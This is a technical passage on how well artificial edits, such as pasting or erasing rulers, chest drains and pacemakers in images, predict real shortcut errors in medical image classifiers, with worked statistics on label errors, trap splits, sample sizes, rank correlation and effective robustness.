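If 100 of 1,000 images of harmless moles contain rulers, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will find 90 of the rulers and wrongly mark 45 of the other 900 images. Rulers are then present in 67% of the 135 marked images (the PPV) and absent from 98.8% of the 865 unmarked images (the NPV). PPV + NPV − 1 is about 0.66, so a true 20-point gap in error rate between images with and without rulers would appear as a gap of about 13 points.

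The same errors affect the edit tests differently. In a removal test, only the images that had no ruler to remove show no effect, so the measured effect is the true effect times PPV. In an insertion test, the base images that already had a ruler show no effect, assuming that a second ruler makes no further difference, so the measured effect is the true effect times NPV. The table uses the same detector and a true effect of 20 points for all three measures, and assumes no case mix and perfect edits.

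| Share of images with the artifact | Natural error gap | Removal | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 10% | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| 50% | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| 80% | 14 | 20 | 14 |

When the artifact is rare, as drains probably are in patients without pneumothorax, label errors alone can make an insertion test seem to exaggerate the harm several times over. When the artifact is common, as drains are among treated patients, the removal test seems to exaggerate the harm instead.

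When an artifact is rare, only the few marked images need checking. Moving the 45 falsely marked images, out of 135, to the other group raises the measured gap from 13 points to almost 20. The unmarked images need checking instead if the artifact is common. If there are too many to check, a random sample from each group, in each true class, gives estimates of PPV and NPV, and dividing the measured gap by PPV + NPV − 1 corrects it. This correction enlarges the gap and the interval around it by the same factor.

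This arithmetic doesn't hold if the label errors and the classifier's errors are related, and they probably often are. For example, a drain detector and a pneumothorax classifier may both miss faint drains. The images labelled as containing drains would then mainly show prominent ones, and the measured gap could be larger than the gap for drains in general. A detector may also mistake a skin fold for a tube in the same radiographs where the classifier mistakes it for the edge of a lung. The procedure of Pahde and colleagues has a similar problem if it ranks the images with the network under test, because the search will tend to find the rulers that this network represents most strongly.

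### Trap splits

Some studies divide an ordinary collection of real images into a trap split instead of collecting unusual images. In a trap split, the link between artifact and diagnosis is strong in the training set and reversed in the test set, so a classifier that learns the link will be wrong on the test set. Some researchers also call test sets with pasted artifacts trap splits, so readers need to check which kind a result comes from.

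Counts from Zaigrajew and colleagues show that sorting images into training and test sets can by itself strengthen or reverse the link between rulers and malignancy. In the 2,594 hand-labelled images, rulers appear in about 59% of malignant lesions and 47% of benign ones, a correlation of only 0.10. In the training part of the first trap split, they appear in 81% of malignant lesions and 31% of benign ones. In the test part, they appear in 8% of malignant lesions and 86% of benign ones.

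Bissoto and colleagues trained two standard networks on such splits. Their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.45 on the trap test sets, about what guessing would give, but 0.79 and 0.72 on dermoscopic images from the Atlas, so the networks had also learned something about lesions. The team then tried a method that trains extra classifiers to recognise the artifacts from the network's internal features and changes those features until the extra classifiers fail. For the smaller network, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.51 on the trap test, which is still chance level, and from 0.72 to 0.76 on the Atlas. They concluded that such methods were not ready to solve the problem.

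They also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, in both training and testing. This raised the smaller network's trap AUROC to 0.62 and the larger one's only to 0.56. Hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie across the lesion, so replacing the background does not fully remove them.

In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) made the trap's strength adjustable and applied the trap to about 20,600 images from the 2019 competition. They labeled the artifacts using detectors trained on the 2018 hand labels. At the lowest setting, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.14 in the training set and 0.16 in the test set. At the highest, it was 0.35 in the training set and −0.34 in the test set.

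With the strongest trap, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.58. A method that focuses on whichever combination of artifacts and diagnosis has the highest error gave 0.68. Replacing everything outside the lesion in the test images with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame then raised its AUROC to 0.74. The same edits raised the ordinary network's AUROC to more than 0.72 without retraining.

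That last result is close to a comparison of the two tests, since one network did badly on real conflicting images and much better after an edit removed most of their artifacts. But the edit also removed the surrounding skin and any information about the lesion's size, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing rulers, or even to removing artifacts as a whole.

Bissoto and colleagues also tested the corrected networks on four outside collections. The new training method helped at every trap strength on PH2, which has 200 dermoscopic images with dark corners like those in the training images. Adding the noise edit helped on PAD-UFES-20, which has smartphone photographs with similar ink marks. Ordinary training worked better on dermoscopic images from the Atlas, which have few dark corners and a different style of ruler. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that performance improved only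 where the test images had artifacts like those in training, and that the networks had learned to ignore those particular artifacts rather than to rely on the lesion.

The explanation is plausible, but four collections are not many, and the new training method also helped on the Atlas's ordinary clinical photographs when the training set was strongly biased, which is a partial exception. The explanation matters for edit tests because a network that has learned to ignore one style of ruler would pass a test that pastes in that style, but could still make errors on photographs from a clinic that uses another.

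A trap split also changes more than one artifact. In the test part of the first split from 2020, dark corners, gel borders and ink move to the benign lesions along with the rulers, while hair and gel bubbles move to the malignant ones. Erasing the rulers from those images would leave the other traps in place, so AUROC should rise by less than it fell under the whole trap. Some artifacts do not reverse at all. In the strongest trap from 2022, gel bubbles have a correlation of about 0.05 with melanoma in both the training and test parts, and patches are associated with benign lesions in both. A comparison with edits therefore needs the counts for each artifact as well as the overall strength of the trap.

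### How many images each group needs

The test set of the first trap split has 529 benign images with rulers and 13 malignant ones. If a classifier got 9 of the 13 malignant images right (69%), the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 42% to 87%. The same accuracy on the 529 benign images would give an interval of 65% to 73%.

With 13 images, the share of melanomas that the classifier misses could be from 13% to 58%. If it misses 40% of the melanomas without rulers, the data are compatible with rulers preventing many misses, making no difference, or causing some, so they can't usefully confirm or contradict the result of an edit test. Estimating the share to within about 10 points either way takes around 80 images at this accuracy, and estimating it to within 5 points takes around 330.

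The gap also depends on the images without the artifact. The test part has 529 benign images with rulers but only about 90 without, and the smaller group limits the precision of the benign comparison. Kina and Petersen divided their 100 test radiographs equally among the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, with 25 in each. An error rate of 50% in one of those groups has a confidence interval from about 32% to 68%.

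Part of the shortage comes from the split, which put 295 of the full collection's 308 malignant images with rulers into the training part to create the strong link. A team that plans to compare the two tests can reserve some of those images before splitting and accept a weaker link in training. Averaging over several trap splits is of limited help. Zaigrajew and colleagues used only one of the five splits for these images because they found that the splits overlapped heavily and had similar biases.

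### Matching the edits to the real images

The removal test should use the images in the natural artifact group. If the natural error gap comes from 529 benign photographs with rulers, the rulers should be erased from those same photographs. Using a more convenient set would add another difference between patients that nobody could separate from edit error and case mix.

An insertion test needs real images with the artifact for comparison, and these may exist in only one class. Rulers are associated with cancer in the trap split's training images, so benign images with rulers are conflicting images, and the test part has plenty of them. The team can therefore check a prediction made by inserting rulers into benign images that lack them. For malignant images, only 13 real images with rulers are available to check the prediction. The test part has 322 benign images with ink but no malignant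 ones, so a team can insert ink into melanomas and record a flip rate but can't check that rate against real images from the test set.

The inserted artifacts should have the same range of sizes, positions and types as the real ones. Type alone can greatly change the result. In the Winkler study, one of the six scale bars made the classifier flag every harmless mole, while two others caused far fewer false alarms. An edit test that used only the worst bar would badly overestimate the false alarms in a clinic that uses one of those two.

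A simple way to match the range is to choose a real ruler at random from the natural artifact group for each base image and copy it in at the same size and position. Over many images, the inserted rulers will then have the same mix of styles and positions as the real ones. If the lesions in the two groups differ in size, matching how often the ruler overlaps the lesion is also worthwhile.

Masks make this copying easier, but they need checking first. Wegley and colleagues store hair and rulers in the same mask file, so an editing program that fills in everything under the mask would remove the hair along with the ruler. Hair is also linked with the diagnosis, as it is slightly more common in benign lesions. Pahde and colleagues derive masks from the parts of the image that a network uses to recognise an artifact. For the microscope circle, those masks mostly follow the border and leave out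 the dark area around it, so an edit based on them would be incomplete.

Researchers can then run the edited images through an artifact detector trained only on real images. If it detects 90% of real rulers, it should also detect about 90% of the inserted ones. Detecting 100% would suggest that the inserted rulers are more conspicuous than real ones. After rulers are removed, the detector should flag no larger a share of the images than it does among photographs that never had a ruler. Comparing the full distributions of detector scores is better than comparing these rates, because two sets of images can have the same share of scores above a threshold even when their scores are otherwise quite different.

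A detector can also use clues other than the artifact. Bissoto and colleagues trained detectors on images with 90% of the pixels blacked out, and AUROC was still 0.88 for rulers and 0.98 for patches. The artifact may have been visible at the edge of some images, and in others the detector may have used something that tends to accompany it, such as the look of a particular camera. A detector like that would still report a ruler after a perfect removal. Training it on equal numbers of images with and without the artifact in each true class at least prevents it from using the diagnosis as a clue, and images where its output doesn't match the editor's result are worth checking by eye.

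### Artifacts in supposedly clean images

Insertion tests assume that the base images do not already contain the artifact. Pahde and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring images among those labelled as clean and found rulers in the dermoscopic images and pacemakers in the CheXpert images.

In the 2019 images, a team that used the smaller label set to choose images without rulers would keep 25,071. By Wegley and colleagues' count, at least 3,185 of those (13%) contain one. NPV would then be 87% at most, so an insertion effect of 20 points would appear as about 17. The effect shrinks more in any class or hospital where rulers are more common.

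Removing images with known artifacts before inserting artificial ones is good practice but may not be enough. Rane and colleagues excluded the 795 images with a real microscope circle before they inserted artificial circles, partly to train a reference classifier on images without the artifact. Yet by the count of Wegley and colleagues, at least 8,392 of the 24,536 remaining images (34%) have some vignetting. This matters if a network responds to a shaded corner as it would to a weak version of a black circle. The team could find out by running the insertion test separately on base images with and without vignetting. If the inserted circle has a clearly smaller effect on images with vignetting, those images already contained a form of the artifact for that classifier.

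## How to calculate agreement across classifiers, images and artifacts

After matching its edits to its real images, a team has an edit effect and a natural error gap for each classifier and artifact. The two can agree in four ways. They can have the same sign, for example when both show rulers causing false alarms. They can rank a set of classifiers in the same order. The images whose predictions change after an edit can be the ones the classifier gets wrong. Or the size of the edit effect can predict the size of the gap. The ranking is enough for a developer choosing between two classifiers, but a hospital forecasting its false alarms needs to predict the size of the gap.

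Suppose a team tests five melanoma classifiers on photographs of 100 harmless moles with rulers and 100 without. Each classifier keeps the same threshold in both tests. The numbers are in percentage points.

| Classifier | Net flip rate when rulers are erased | Natural error gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 11 |
| D | 14 | 14 |
| E | 21 | 16 |

### Sign, order and size

The edit effect and the gap have the same sign for four of the five classifiers. This is weak evidence, because all five gaps are positive, so four signs would match however we shuffled the edit effects. Classifier A's edit effect of −1 could come from 3 moles flagged only with the ruler and 4 flagged only without it, in which case its 95% interval is about −6 to 4. It is safer to count a sign only when its interval excludes zero and to report the others as undecided.

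For order, the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. With n classifiers, and d the difference between a classifier's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Only A and B change places, so the sum of d² is 2 and the rank correlation is 0.90. A count of pairs is easier to interpret. In 9 of the 10 pairs, the classifier with the smaller edit effect also has the smaller natural gap. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), a paper on scores for computer-written text, reports the argument that counting pairs is closer to how people use those scores.

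For size, fit a straight line:

natural error gap = a + b × edit effect

Here the intercept a is 4.8 and the slope b is 0.58. If the edits were perfect and case mix added the same number of points for every classifier, b would be 1 and a would be the case-mix term. The intercept suggests that a classifier unaffected by rulers would still have a gap of about 5 points. A classifier whose edit effect is 10 points larger tends to have a gap only about 6 points larger. The edits may exaggerate the effect of a ruler, or sampling error in the edit effects may have flattened the line, as noise in a predictor generally does. In an insertion test, label errors can flatten it too. For a sixth classifier with an edit effect of 10 points, the line predicts a gap of 11 points, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 4 to 17.

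A correlation can't replace the slope. If every natural gap were twice as large, both the rank correlation and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, r, would stay the same, but the forecast would be wrong by a factor of two.

The same statistics can compare artifacts within one classifier, for example to check whether ink is more harmful than rulers in both tests. Pooling classifiers and artifacts can produce a misleading correlation. If five classifiers are tested on dark corners and ink, and dark corners have large effects in both tests while ink has small ones, the ten pooled points will have a high correlation even if the five points for each artifact show no relation.

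### Which images flip and which are wrong

Only a removal test allows an image-by-image comparison, because it edits the same real photograph that the classifier got right or wrong. An insertion test adds a ruler to a photograph of a mole taken without one, so we don't know how the classifier would have scored the same mole beside a real ruler.

Take classifier D and the 100 harmless moles with rulers:

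| | Wrong with the ruler | Right with the ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction flips when the ruler is erased | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Prediction stays the same | 13 | 67 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Flips and errors coincide for 84 of the moles (17 + 67). If they were unrelated, they would still coincide for about 62, since most moles neither flip nor cause an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

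kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.62) ÷ 0.38 = 0.58

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) examine kappa as a measure of whether two classifiers make mistakes on the same images. Kappa can reach 1 only if the two counts being compared are equal, so with 20 flips and 30 errors among the 100 moles here, it can be at most 0.74. Estimates of kappa are also noisy, and in their simulations the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. For the 100 moles, the interval runs from roughly 0.40 to 0.76.

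A more basic problem is that any edit that lowers scores, even a clumsy smear, will produce a respectable kappa on harmless moles, because a flip from "melanoma" to "harmless" can happen only where the classifier had raised a false alarm. The team can check for this problem by erasing a same-sized strip of plain skin from the same photographs and calculating kappa again. It can also use a reference classifier trained without rulers. If rulers caused the 17 false alarms that the edit corrected, the reference classifier should get most of those moles right and do worse on the 13 that stayed wrong.

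### How to bootstrap by patient

One patient may contribute a dozen photographs with the same skin, camera and dermatologist. Treating them as a dozen independent observations makes intervals too narrow. The bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole patients:

1. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many as the original. Take all of each patient's photographs and their edited copies.
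2. Recalculate both numbers for every classifier from that sample, and then the statistic.
3. Repeat 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The edit effect and the gap also both subtract something from the error rate on the real ruler photographs, so if a classifier happens to do badly on those photographs, both numbers rise. Calculating the edit effect from a random half of the patients and the gap from the other half removes this false agreement but widens the intervals.

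The interval applies only to the five classifiers tested. To generalise to other classifiers, the team has to resample the classifiers as well. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) measured how much this matters for programs that summarise text. The paper used half of the programs and half of the documents to calculate 95% intervals for the correlation between an automatic score and human ratings, then checked whether the intervals contained the correlation in the other halves. Resampling only the documents gave intervals that contained it 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the data. Resampling the programs as well raised this to between 82% and 98%.

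### Too few classifiers

Resampling five classifiers does not work well, because a resample contains only 3.4 different ones on average. The rank correlation of 0.90 is also less certain than it looks. Of the 120 ways to order five classifiers, 5 would agree at least this well with a given order, so a random order would give 0.90 or more about 4% of the time. The usual approximate confidence interval runs from −0.17 to nearly 1, though it is rough for so few classifiers.

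A Pearson correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.91 with 12 classifiers and 0.52 to 0.82 with 50. Five training runs of one network don't count as five classifiers, since they tend to learn similar things.

For machine translation, *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that the correlation between the automatic score BLEU and human ratings was 1 among the German–English systems that people had ranked second to fifth, but −1 among the top four. In image classification, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) attributes several of its conflicts with earlier findings to the small sets of models in the earlier work, and mostly reproduces those findings when it uses similarly small sets.

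Adding more classifiers won't help much if the measurements of the natural gaps are noisy. If the true gaps vary between classifiers with a standard deviation of 5 points, and independent sampling error also has a standard deviation of 5 points, even an edit test that predicted the true gaps perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured gaps.

### Deliberately extreme classifiers

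Researchers often train one classifier with a very strong shortcut to check that an edit test can detect the shortcut. This check is sensible, but including that classifier in a correlation can create agreement that the other classifiers do not show.

Suppose five ordinary classifiers have edit effects of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 points and natural gaps of 11, 9, 12, 8 and 10 points. The correlation between edit effect and natural gap is −0.30. Adding a sixth classifier, trained on data in which every melanoma had a ruler and no harmless mole did, with an edit effect of 60 and a gap of 55, raises the correlation to 0.99, although the edit test is no better at separating the other five. The rank correlation is less sensitive but still rises from −0.30 to 0.26.

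This can happen with real data too. Among 22 English–German translation systems, Mathur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between one automatic score and human ratings, but it fell to −0.01 when they left out two outliers. They identify outliers by how far a system's human rating lies from the median. They ignore the automatic score, because a disagreement between the two may reveal a fault in the score. For the tests on rulers, a paper can use the natural error gap in place of the human rating to identify the extreme classifier, then report the correlation with and without it.

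### Better classifiers do better on everything

A third false correlation comes from differences in the classifiers' general quality. Suppose that none of five classifiers responds to real rulers. Harmless moles with rulers score 0.5 higher because they look more worrying, and the sharp edges of pasted rulers happen to raise scores by 0.5 too. The classifiers differ only in how well they separate harmless moles from melanomas. The mean scores of the two groups are between 1 and 3 standard deviations apart, with the threshold halfway between them.

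Inserting a ruler raises the false-positive rates of five classifiers, ordered from weakest to strongest, by 19, 17, 15, 12 and 9 points. Each classifier's natural error gap equals its increase, so the correlation is perfect and the slope is 1, even though no classifier has learned the shortcut. A better classifier has fewer moles with scores near the threshold, so a small shift in its scores causes fewer errors.

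Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction for this problem. They worked with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and with newer test sets whose photographs differ from it in some way. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on one of these sets, ImageNetV2, almost perfectly among 78 standard models, so a high score there mostly showed that a model was good in general. They therefore defined:

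**effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary accuracy**

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted only to standard models, those without special training for robustness or extra data. The line is straight after each accuracy p is converted to its logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If the line lowers every logit by 0.5, the expected accuracies are 70.8% and 84.5%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +4.2 points and the second −8.5, even though the second is more accurate on both sets.

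For rulers, ordinary accuracy would be the share of harmless moles without rulers that a classifier gets right, and the shifted data would be harmless moles with rulers. The team could fit the line to reference classifiers of varying quality that never saw rulers in training. The line would then also account for much of the effect of case mix, although the unfamiliar object may confuse these classifiers a little. The team would fit a second line for the edited images, then correlate how far above or below the line each tested classifier falls in the two tests. In the example above, these differences are all zero, so the false agreement disappears.

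Effective robustness results depend on the line used to predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.98 between robustness and how far training had progressed when it measures robustness as the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy, but −0.56 when it uses effective robustness. Its 24 models had ordinary accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, and the paper acknowledges that this range is too narrow to determine the line.

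When a shortcut is present, the points may not follow a straight line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that they form a moon shape. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) report that in some real datasets, models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the shifted data. A positive correlation across all the images can hide this pattern, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models to tell normal from abnormal chest radiographs and tested them on radiographs from another hospital system. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 radiographs, 77% of the total.

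The researchers had searched for images with that pattern, so they were likely to find some. But the pattern also held for models they had kept out of the search, and random subsets did not show it. The proportion of images with support devices, a label that includes drains and pacemakers, also differed between the selected images and the full set. A team studying drains should therefore fit separate lines for aligned and conflicting images within each true class.

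### What large comparisons on everyday photographs found

Taori and colleagues also asked whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. They tested 204 models on images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, and on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes calculated to cause errors. They then correlated the results with effective robustness on four sets of real photographs or video frames, excluding the standard models used to fit the line.

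| Real images | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, new photographs collected like the originals | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Correlations varied a good deal between corruptions, and between versions of the same corruption. Gaussian blur had a correlation of 0.40 with ObjectNet when the team used a published set of blurred files, and −0.07 when they blurred the images in memory with their own code. They kept the versions separate because JPEG compression can change accuracy. For a test with rulers, this means saving the original and the edited copy in exactly the same way.

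Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, found stronger relations. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, where training on one corruption tends to help with others in the same group, and built thousands of test sets from different selections of corruptions. Across 21 models and five sets of natural images, the correlation averaged 0.67 for test sets with three corruptions from each of two groups and 0.75 for test sets with three from each of the six groups. Two established corruption benchmarks averaged 0.70 and 0.65.

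The choice of corruptions probably matters, but it can't explain the whole difference from the earlier study. On ImageNetV2, the two established benchmarks had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for corruptions. Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as the drop in accuracy, without adjusting for ordinary accuracy. They write that the models they compared had similar ordinary accuracies, but Taori and colleagues measured 70% for one of them, ResNet-18, and 84% for another, a much larger network trained on Instagram photographs. Some of the higher correlation may therefore reflect the models' general quality.

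The closest recent update, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), tested models that label each pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. Average performance under 15 artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with performance in real bad weather and darkness. The correlation was 0.87 for snow alone, 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did.

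Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that corruptions are a reliable proxy on average. But these are again raw performance scores, so much of the 0.76 could come from some models being better at everything. The older figures may also be a poor guide to current models. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that models handle the standard ImageNet corruptions increasingly well, and offers harder ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025) finds that the ranking of models can change with the strength of a corruption, which is a reason to test rulers of more than one size.

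### How far blur resembles a pasted ruler

Blur removes detail from the whole image, whatever the diagnosis, and the test measures how well a model classifies images with less detail. A pasted ruler leaves most of the image intact, and its effect depends on how strongly rulers were correlated with melanoma in the training data. Dark corners are the common artifact most like an ordinary corruption such as blur, because they change the brightness of a large area.

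The comparisons also use different kinds of real images. ImageNetV2 does not consist of blurred photographs, so there was little reason to expect errors on artificially blurred images to predict errors on it. A ruler test compares pasted rulers with real ones, which should favour agreement, as it did for snow. The weak result for fog suggests that an edit can share a name with a real condition but affect a model differently. None of these correlations can be used as an estimate for rulers or drains, but tests on those artifacts also need to adjust for ordinary accuracy.

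## Experiments that set the strength of the shortcut during training

Researchers can also create a shortcut by choosing training images in which an artifact accompanies the disease more or less often. They train a classifier at each strength of this association, then test all the classifiers on edited and unedited images. This lets them check whether both tests identify the classifiers trained with the strongest association. Weng and colleagues did this with pacemakers, drains and rulers, and Xing and colleagues with the direction of the X-ray beam.

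### A coloured square on photographs of dogs

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a simple experiment with small photographs of dogs, ships and cars. Some of the dog photographs used for training had a coloured square in the lower right corner. As the share of dog photographs with a square rose, the network became less accurate both on an edit test, which used ships with the same square pasted in, and on unedited photographs of dogs without the square.

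These conditions are nearly ideal for agreement. The square on the ships is identical to the one used in training, so there is no edit error. If the researchers picked the dogs at random, there is no difference in case mix either. Tests with pacemakers or drains have neither advantage.

### How the diffusion edits work

Weng and colleagues edit images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. To erase a pacemaker, they add noise to the radiograph and use the model to remove it in 160 small steps. At each step, a separate pacemaker detector scores an estimate of the finished image, and the program adjusts the image to lower that score. A penalty keeps the result close to the original. In the second half of the steps, the program also restores everything outside the region that has changed most. To insert a pacemaker, the program adjusts the image to raise the detector's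 score instead.

An older method, DiME, reran the whole noise-removal process at every step so that the detector could score a clean picture. Using a quick estimate instead cut the time to edit 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes, which makes it practical to edit a whole test set.

The method depends heavily on the detector. According to Weng and colleagues, most failed edits happen because the detector stops guiding the changes once its own prediction flips. Some of the artifact may still be visible at that point.

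### Twelve classifiers with known shortcuts

The experiment has four tasks, three medical and one with faces:

| Label | Artifact | Collection | Training images | Balanced test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | CheXpert | 1,395 | 388 |
| Pneumothorax | Chest drain | NIH | 2,771 | 1,728 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler | ISIC 2018 | 814 | 508 |
| Age group | Smile | CelebA | 10,000 | 1,000 |

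For each task, Weng and colleagues built three training sets, in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive images contained the artifact, and trained a standard network on each. In the 50% set, the artifact is not linked to the label. The paper gives these percentages only for positive images, but the artifact must have been correspondingly rarer in the negative images for it to be linked to the label in the other two sets.

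Each classifier was then tested on three sets of images. The first contained real images with the same link as in training, and the second was a balanced set of real images. The third was the balanced set after the program had removed the artifact from images that had it and added it to those that didn't. The table gives all the published results, with the AUROC drop calculated from the first two tests. As before, a positive effect means that the artifact raises the score.

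| Artifact | Positives with it in training | AUROC, training link | AUROC, balanced | AUROC drop | AUROC, artifacts flipped | Mean absolute score change | Removal effect | Insertion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
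| Drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Ruler | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ruler | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Smile | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
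| Smile | 75% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Smile | 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

Within each task, the AUROC drop and the mean absolute score change rank the three classifiers in the same order, so the two measures agree on all 12 pairs of classifiers. This agreement supports the paper's conclusion that the edits detect the shortcut. In the conference version, Weng and Pegios add that two more powerful kinds of network, ConvNeXt and ViT, show the same trend.

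The agreement is weaker across tasks. The most biased drain and smile classifiers both have an AUROC drop of 0.33, but the edits change the drain classifier's scores by 0.13 on average and the smile classifier's by 0.32. The smile classifier trained without any link has a score change of 0.14, slightly more than the most biased drain classifier's. After excluding two ties, the classifier with the larger AUROC drop also has the larger score change in 37 of 52 pairs from different tasks.

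Across all twelve classifiers, the correlation between the AUROC drop and the mean absolute score change is 0.76. It falls to 0.15 without the four classifiers trained at 100%, which are extreme by design. Leaving out the three drain classifiers instead raises it to 0.92, but the only reason to leave them out would be that they don't fit the trend.

### Why the sizes differ between tasks

Part of the mismatch comes from ignoring the sign of the score changes. The four classifiers trained without a link have unsigned changes of 0.03 to 0.14, which differ between tasks for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. The average of the signed removal and insertion effects is close to zero for all four, between −0.005 and 0.025. With this average, the correlation with the AUROC drop rises to 0.90 for all twelve classifiers, and to 0.69 without the four extreme classifiers. The second correlation is encouraging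 but weak evidence, because with only eight classifiers its usual 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.94.

Unlike AUROC, the average score change also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Halving all the scores would halve the average change but leave the AUROC the same. A drain classifier with scores between 0.3 and 0.6 could therefore have a large AUROC drop and a small score change. Dividing the score change by the standard deviation of the scores would correct for this, as would counting errors at a threshold in both tests. The paper reports neither the spread of the scores nor the errors.

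Some of the drops are also too small to measure well. If the test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative images, the 95% interval for the ruler classifier's drop of 0.04 at the 75% link would run from about −0.02 to 0.10. The paper gives no figures for how much the results vary between training runs.

### The small effect of removing drains

The insertion and removal tests disagree most clearly for the most biased drain classifier. Its AUROC is 0.33 lower on balanced images, and inserting a drain raises its average score by 0.22, but removing one lowers it by only 0.04. At the 75% link, insertion raises the score by 0.10 and removal lowers it by 0.01. For pacemakers, removal has larger effects than insertion, so the editing method does not always understate the effect of removal.

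The edits may have left the drains partly visible. When Weng and colleagues checked their edits on images that contained the artifact, removal changed the detector's score by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers, 0.37 for rulers and 0.22 for drains. DiME's edits also changed the score least for drains, by 0.25. The change would also be small if the detector was unsure about many of the drains before the edits, but incomplete removal is a plausible explanation. If a short length of tube is enough for the classifier, erasing the rest would have little effect on its prediction.

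Some of the images labelled with drains may not have had a drain to remove. Annotators had labelled drains only in images with pneumothorax. The labels for the other images came from the most confident predictions of a network trained on 3,543 annotated images. Label errors can't easily explain the whole difference, though. Half of the images labelled with drains in the balanced set show a pneumothorax. Even if every drain label in the other half were wrong, the measured effect of removal would be half the true effect, provided that the labels in the first half are right and that removing a real drain has a similar effect with or without pneumothorax. Label errors could then reduce an effect of 0.22 to 0.11, but not to 0.04.

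A third possibility is that the removal result is right and the classifier also uses other signs that a patient has been treated. Patients with drains may also have other tubes or be imaged in bed. A classifier trained on data in which every pneumothorax had a drain could learn all of these signs, and any one of them might be enough for a high score. Erasing the tube would leave the other signs in place, while adding a tube to an untreated chest would supply a missing one. The AUROC drop would be large because it reflects all the signs together.

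The insertion effect might also be too high. A generated drain could be more conspicuous than a real one, or the editor could add signs of pneumothorax along with the drain, despite the team's precautions.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the published averages can't distinguish between them. Average scores for each combination of drain and pneumothorax would show whether scores were already so high that removing the drain could lower them only slightly. A radiologist could also check a few dozen edited images for remaining tube. If the tubes are gone and the effect is still 0.04, other signs of treatment are the more likely explanation.

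### Ten strengths of a link between view and effusion

Weng and Pegios note that their method suits small, local artifacts and would need changes to edit features that affect the whole image. Xing and colleagues studied one such feature, the view, which is the direction of the X-ray beam. In a posteroanterior (PA) radiograph, the beam enters through the back of a standing patient. In an anteroposterior (AP) radiograph, it enters through the front, often because the patient is too ill to stand.

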